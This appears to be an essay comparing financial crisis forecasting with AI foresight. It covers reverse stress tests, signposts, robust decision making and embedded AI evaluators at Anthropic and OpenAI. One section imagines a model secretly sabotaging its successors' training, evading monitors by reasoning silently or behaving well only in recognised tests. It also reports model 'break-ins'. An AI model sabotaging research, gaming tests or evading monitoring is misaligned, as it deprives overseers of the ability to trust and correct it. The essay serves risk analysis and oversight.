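Three false alarms in a row are weak evidence that a forecaster has no skill. If a forecaster as good as this signal issues three warnings, the chance that all three are false is (190/230)³, or about 56%. For someone who warns at random, it is 0.95³, or about 86%. Ten false alarms in a row are stronger evidence, since a skilled forecaster would have that record about 15% of the time and a random one about 60%. Batra's failed prediction of a depression in 1990 does not by itself show that his reasoning was worthless. His clearer fault was to present the depression as a certainty, which gave readers no way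 to work out how much caution was justified. A forecaster who repeatedly gives a one-in-six chance is accurate if the event fails to happen five times in six.

The result depends on how common breaks are. If they come in 1% of periods, the same alarm means only a 4% chance of a break. If they come in 30%, it means a 63% chance. This helps to explain why METR's report in November alarmed Kokotajlo's group of forecasters, who already expected a break, far more than it would alarm someone who reasons from the history of electricity. They can agree on every figure in the report and still disagree about what to do. There are no past cases of transformative AI to count, so nobody can settle the starting odds that way, and the example's other figures, 80% and 20%, are equally hard to estimate for it.

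People who disagree about the odds can still agree on cheap preparations. If protection costs 1% of the loss, it is worth buying whether the chance of that loss is 4% or 63%. Kapoor and Narayanan argue for measures that make society more resilient and against "extraordinary interventions", which restrict companies before any harm has occurred or bypass normal lawmaking. Three weeks after their essay appeared, the American government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Given the odds Kapoor and Narayanan assign, such a measure would be worthwhile only if it prevented an enormous loss, and it would also do harm if AI turns out to be normal.

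A low probability is therefore not enough reason for scenario planners to drop a story. The Dutch futurists who dismissed radical outlooks as implausible did not weigh how much harm the events would do or how easily people could prepare for them. Lehman put the odds of a meltdown in house prices at 5%, and even at those odds, a lender should have protected itself if it could do so for less than 5% of its likely loss in a meltdown. Adding a story to a set also takes far less effort than acting on it, so the bar for including one should be lower. A set has room for only a few stories, though, so planners will do best to choose the unlikely events that would change what their readers do.

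The rule gives poor guidance when the possible loss is human extinction, as in one ending of AI 2027. If planners treat that loss as unlimited, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it justifies any expense, so they would have to act on every alarm. They then need some other limit, such as evidence that a measure would reduce the danger.

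## What would make AI foresight less likely to miss a break?

Scenario planners have proposed many repairs to their method, but few researchers have tested whether it works. The RAND researchers who reviewed 52 studies for the European Environment Agency found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims that people often make about scenarios. Even the one study that linked scenarios to higher profits doesn't show that scenarios caused them, because well-run companies may be more likely to use scenarios. Other studies measured how participants rated their own conversation skills after a scenario project, or whether their opinions shifted after a workshop. Managers may also reject a scenario when they see no way to respond to the threat in it.

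One of the reviewers, Robert Lempert, had developed an alternative called robust decision making, so he had some reason to judge ordinary scenarios strictly. But the evidence for the alternatives is no stronger, and consists mostly of small experiments and arguments from past failures.

### Starting from the failure

In a reverse stress test, analysts assume that a bank has failed and look for events that could have caused it. Britain's Financial Services Authority began requiring this in a rule published in December 2009. At Northern Rock, subprime losses could not have explained a failure, so the obvious place to look next was the bank's dependence on loans from other banks. Analysts must also connect the first event to the failure, which makes it harder to leave out how damage spreads, as the Federal Reserve did in 2007.

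Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, propose a similar procedure for companies as the first of four principles for planning when nobody can estimate reliable probabilities. Planners list the company's objectives and the best and worst results they can imagine for each. They then make the worst result worse and ask whether anything could cause it. If they think nothing could, they write down their reasons. Otherwise they extend the range again, until they reach a result they cannot explain. They work back to the forces that matter most only after that.

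Some evidence supports the change of viewpoint. Wright and Goodwin cite a 1989 experiment in which people thought of more causes for an event when they imagined it had already happened. But a longer list may still omit the cause that matters, and people working back from a failure often overlook whole branches of possible causes. Wright and Goodwin illustrated their procedure with an imaginary taxi firm and did not test it on real planners.

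### An AI failure, worked backwards

Suppose that in spring 2028 staff at a leading AI company discover that its best model has been sabotaging the training of its successors for months. They no longer know which of their models they can trust.

This would be possible if the model did much of the company's research, and so had the opportunity, if it tended to work against its developers' intentions, and if the staff's monitoring missed what it did. The company would also have to have carried on despite earlier warnings, since a model would probably have misbehaved in smaller ways first.

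Analysts would then look for the causes of each condition. Monitoring could fail because the model can do long tasks without writing out its reasoning, or because it recognises tests and behaves well in them. The company could ignore warnings because a rival is close behind.

That last cause affects the others too. If each condition has a 30% chance and they are independent, the chance of all four is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. Suppose instead that there is an even chance of a close race between companies, and that each condition has a 50% chance in a race and 10% otherwise. Each still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance of all four rises to about 3%, nearly four times as high. Planners who rated the conditions one at a time would miss this, just as planners before 2008 could have rated rising house prices and short-term borrowing as moderate risks and missed the combined risk.

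Each condition suggests something to watch. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives early evidence on the last one. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

| Condition | What to watch | Reading in autumn 2026 |
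|---|---|---|
| Models do much of the research | How much AI speeds up progress | Anthropic's progress about twice as fast as before, perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI, by METR's estimate |
| Models work against their developers' intentions | Rule-breaking in tests and in use inside the company | Four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed between July and September |
| Monitoring misses it | How hard a task a model can do without written reasoning | GPT-6 Astra apparently past a mark forecast for 2028 |
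| The company carries on | What it does when it may have crossed its own threshold | A possible early crossing, which METR and Anthropic judged differently |

None of these readings makes the outcome likely, and the break-ins were reckless but not concealed. But a board could ask for all four every quarter. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, is already checking a similar series of conditions inside OpenAI. Its researchers are asking whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether tests can provoke this behavior, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

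### Building stories from events

Planners can start with particular events and trends, ask what each could lead to, and group the results into stories at the end, instead of fitting each story to a corner of a grid. The RAND researchers thought starting this way left more room for surprising combinations. In the National Intelligence Council's 2008 project, it might have kept the analysts' question about financial contagion under consideration, because the team would not have had to merge it with every other cause of slow growth.

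The evidence is indirect. Van Notten found breaks almost only in studies that built their scenarios by intuition, but planners who use axes often work intuitively too, so his comparison does not test one method against the other. Planners who start from events also have to choose which combinations to use. The five events of 2026 that the AI scenario sets mostly missed can combine in 31 ways, and a team that has to pick four of these combinations may again pick the most familiar.

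Wright and Goodwin's second principle, to start from what people want, offers some guidance. Nobody can predict a particular invention, but planners can often work out how governments, rivals and customers would react to one. In a study Wright and Goodwin cite, university students who played the parties to six conflicts forecast the outcomes accurately. The AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027 partly in this way, working through one period at a time and running tabletop exercises in which people played companies and governments. Someone playing the US Commerce Department might well have thought of using export controls against a released model.

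### One compulsory break

A simpler rule is to include at least one story in which a trend breaks in every set. This would have protected the radical ideas that Dutch futurists liked early in their projects and later dropped as implausible. To be useful, the rule should apply to the set's predetermined elements. Shell's planners would then have had to write a story in which globalisation reversed. All four AI sets already include very fast progress, so they would need a different break, such as a collapse in AI financing while the technology keeps improving.

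Wright and Goodwin would keep some surprises out of scenarios. They note that planners build scenarios from chains of causes that begin in the present, and that a meteor strike or a malicious rumour has no such chain, so forcing it in could spoil the story. Their third principle is therefore to borrow from crisis management and keep a separate portfolio of crises, chosen because each would need a different response. The World Economic Forum's 2007 list shows the weakness of this approach, since its experts named an asset-price collapse but did not describe the run on short-term debt. A break whose causes planners can trace probably belongs in a full scenario, and the rest in the portfolio.

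No study seems to have compared scenario sets written with and without such a rule. Planners might also write the required scenario carelessly, or users might skip it, as Britain's health department did with both scenarios that contained a market correction.

### Plans that survive many futures

Lempert and his RAND colleagues start from a plan instead of a forecast. In robust decision making, analysts run the plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time. They search the results for conditions in which the plan fails, change the plan to handle them, and run it again. They do not need to agree on probabilities first, and they test far more futures than the four in a typical scenario set.

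The table gives invented costs for three plans for a hospital that depends on AI models. A government might withdraw those models, as the US government withdrew two of Anthropic's in June 2026.

| Plan | No withdrawal | One supplier's models withdrawn | All leading models withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 10 | 50 | 70 |
| Two suppliers | 13 | 18 | 73 |
| Two suppliers, and staff trained to work without AI | 18 | 20 | 28 |

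The third plan is the cheapest in only one case, but it never costs more than 8 above the cheapest plan, while the other two can cost 42 and 45 above it. If only one supplier's models are at risk, the third plan beats the first when the chance of a withdrawal is above about 21%, because it costs 8 more if there is no withdrawal and saves 30 if there is one. The hospital's managers need only decide whether the chance is above or below that threshold, which is easier than estimating it.

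Wright and Goodwin's fourth principle leads to similar plans. They recommend judging each option by whether a company can scale it up or down, whether it adds a different technology or set of customers, and whether the company can insure against the worst result. The insurance test can mislead in a regime shift because the shift can also hurt the insurer. AIG sold many investors protection before 2008, then needed a rescue itself.

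When Lempert and his colleagues tried their method with a Californian water agency, managers in the workshops came to understand the challenges of climate change better and changed their views on how to respond. This does not show that the agency later coped better. The method's main weakness is its computer model. The Federal Reserve could have run its 2007 model ten thousand times without producing a bank run, because the model had no banks that could fail. None of the four AI scenario sets uses robust decision making. The Forum's "no-regret" strategies have a similar aim but cover only four futures.

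### The Bank of England after Bernanke

In spring 2021 the Bank of England expected British inflation to stay close to its 2% target. Inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke to review its forecasting, and in April 2024 he reported that other central banks had made similar errors. He attributed these errors largely to shocks that were hard to foresee, such as the jump in energy prices, but he also found out-of-date software and serious faults in the Bank's main model.

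Bernanke recommended that the Bank of England pay less attention to its central forecast and publish alternative scenarios beside it. He also recommended dropping its fan charts, which surround the forecast with widening bands of probability. The bands depend heavily on past errors, so they are likely to be too narrow when the system changes. A scenario can show what the Bank would do if its main assumptions proved wrong.

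The Bank has followed much of this advice. From August 2024 its interest rate committee discussed three cases for how long high inflation would last. In May 2025 it published two scenarios with modelled figures, one with weaker demand and one in which wages and prices kept rising faster. That November it redesigned its report, and committee members began explaining their votes individually.

It is too early to know whether this improves decisions. Both 2025 scenarios were mild, and neither involved a financial breakdown. The Bank studies such events separately in stress tests, including one it is now running on a fall in the value of AI companies. Mishkin's 2007 speech made the same separation. The Bank could bring the two closer together by showing in its main report how the events in one severe stress test would affect inflation and unemployment.

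### Signposts that trigger action

A warning is easier to ignore if nobody has agreed what to do about it. With a signpost, people agree in advance on a measurement, a level and an action. After 2008, bank regulators built one from Borio and Lowe's work on credit booms. Under their guide, banks start to hold extra capital when private credit as a share of national output is 2 percentage points above its trend, and the requirement rises in a straight line to 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets at 10 points. Regulators have to decide whether to follow the guide, and some depart from it.

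AI companies have made similar commitments to add safeguards if they get certain results. The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's early warning threshold shows how these commitments can fail. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic called it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2, although it thought its central estimate, just under 2, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

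A precise threshold needs a precise measurement, which was missing here. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. In an earlier review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating such effects.

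Acting on the range would be safer. Anthropic could take easy precautions once the top of the range passes 2, and burdensome ones once the middle does. This would cause more false alarms, but an easy precaution can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that companies should honour their thresholds even when they think a crossing should not count, because otherwise they will find reasons to carry on. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, since companies would not write strict rules if they could never relax them. A company could meet both concerns by letting an outsider measure the signpost and by refusing to change the threshold while a decision depends on it.

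### Frequent scored updates

Some forecasters already publish dated predictions about AI, revise them regularly and check the results. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panel every month, and the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario within a year. This helps address the slow revision of forecasts seen in 2008.

Weather forecasters estimate probabilities well, probably because they learn the outcome within days. Wright and Goodwin cite a study of about 28,000 predictions in which Philip Tetlock found that political and economic experts often explained their errors away, for example by insisting that only the timing was wrong. Scoring forecasts against outcomes makes errors harder to explain away.

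However, scoring can also reward people who underestimate rare breaks. The Brier score, a common method, is the squared difference between the probability and the result, so lower is better. Suppose a break has a 5% chance each year, and one forecaster says 5% while another says 1%. In a year without a break, the first scores 0.0025 and the second 0.0001. The second stays ahead until the first break, and there is a 60% chance that none will happen in ten years. A company that promoted its best-scoring forecaster after ten years would therefore probably promote the one who underestimated the risk.

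Forecasters can reduce this problem by scoring predictions about signs that change more often, such as the four in the table above. They would then have dozens of results to learn from before any disaster.

### Examiners inside the companies

The companies that build AI models keep much of the best evidence about AI progress private, so outsiders cannot watch it for signs of a break, just as they could not see the banks' guarantees before 2008.

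In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic likened them to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require it to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

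The terms for METR's November assessment of Anthropic's progress were looser, since Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic defended its heavy redactions by saying that the details could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. METR began the work in August, before the October announcement, so later reports may show more.

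OpenAI followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. METR will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed in its largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one contract in detail. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models for six weeks, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can see the models' raw reasoning, selected safety tests and many transcripts. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. An unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the board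 of OpenAI's foundation.

The ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a serious gap, because the public will learn least about the models that matter most for an early warning. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before release.

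Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the team may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

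Unlike American bank examiners, who can order changes but normally keep their findings secret, these AI assessors can publish some of their findings but cannot order anything. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The years before 2008 give this objection some support. The US Securities and Exchange Commission supervised the largest investment banks, including Lehman, under a programme they had joined voluntarily. The commission's chairman ended the programme in September 2008 because he had concluded that voluntary regulation did not work. Compulsory supervision was no guarantee either, since examiners were already working inside Citigroup before the crisis.

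Publishing evidence may therefore matter as much as access. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should share the data behind their judgements. Outside scientists, who gain less from fast progress, could then reach their own conclusions and tell good evaluators from lenient ones. Regulators did something similar in May 2009, when they published estimated losses for each of the 19 largest American banks and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. Investors then became more willing to lend to banks, though the government's promise to supply missing capital also helped. Anthropic replies that some information would help malicious users or competitors. That is a good reason to withhold model designs but a weaker one to withhold the measured speed of progress.

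Apollo's pilot has already tested the arrangement. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the work, which could leave Apollo unable to say whether the models can act against their users. Apollo could disclose this because its terms let it describe the limits on its work.
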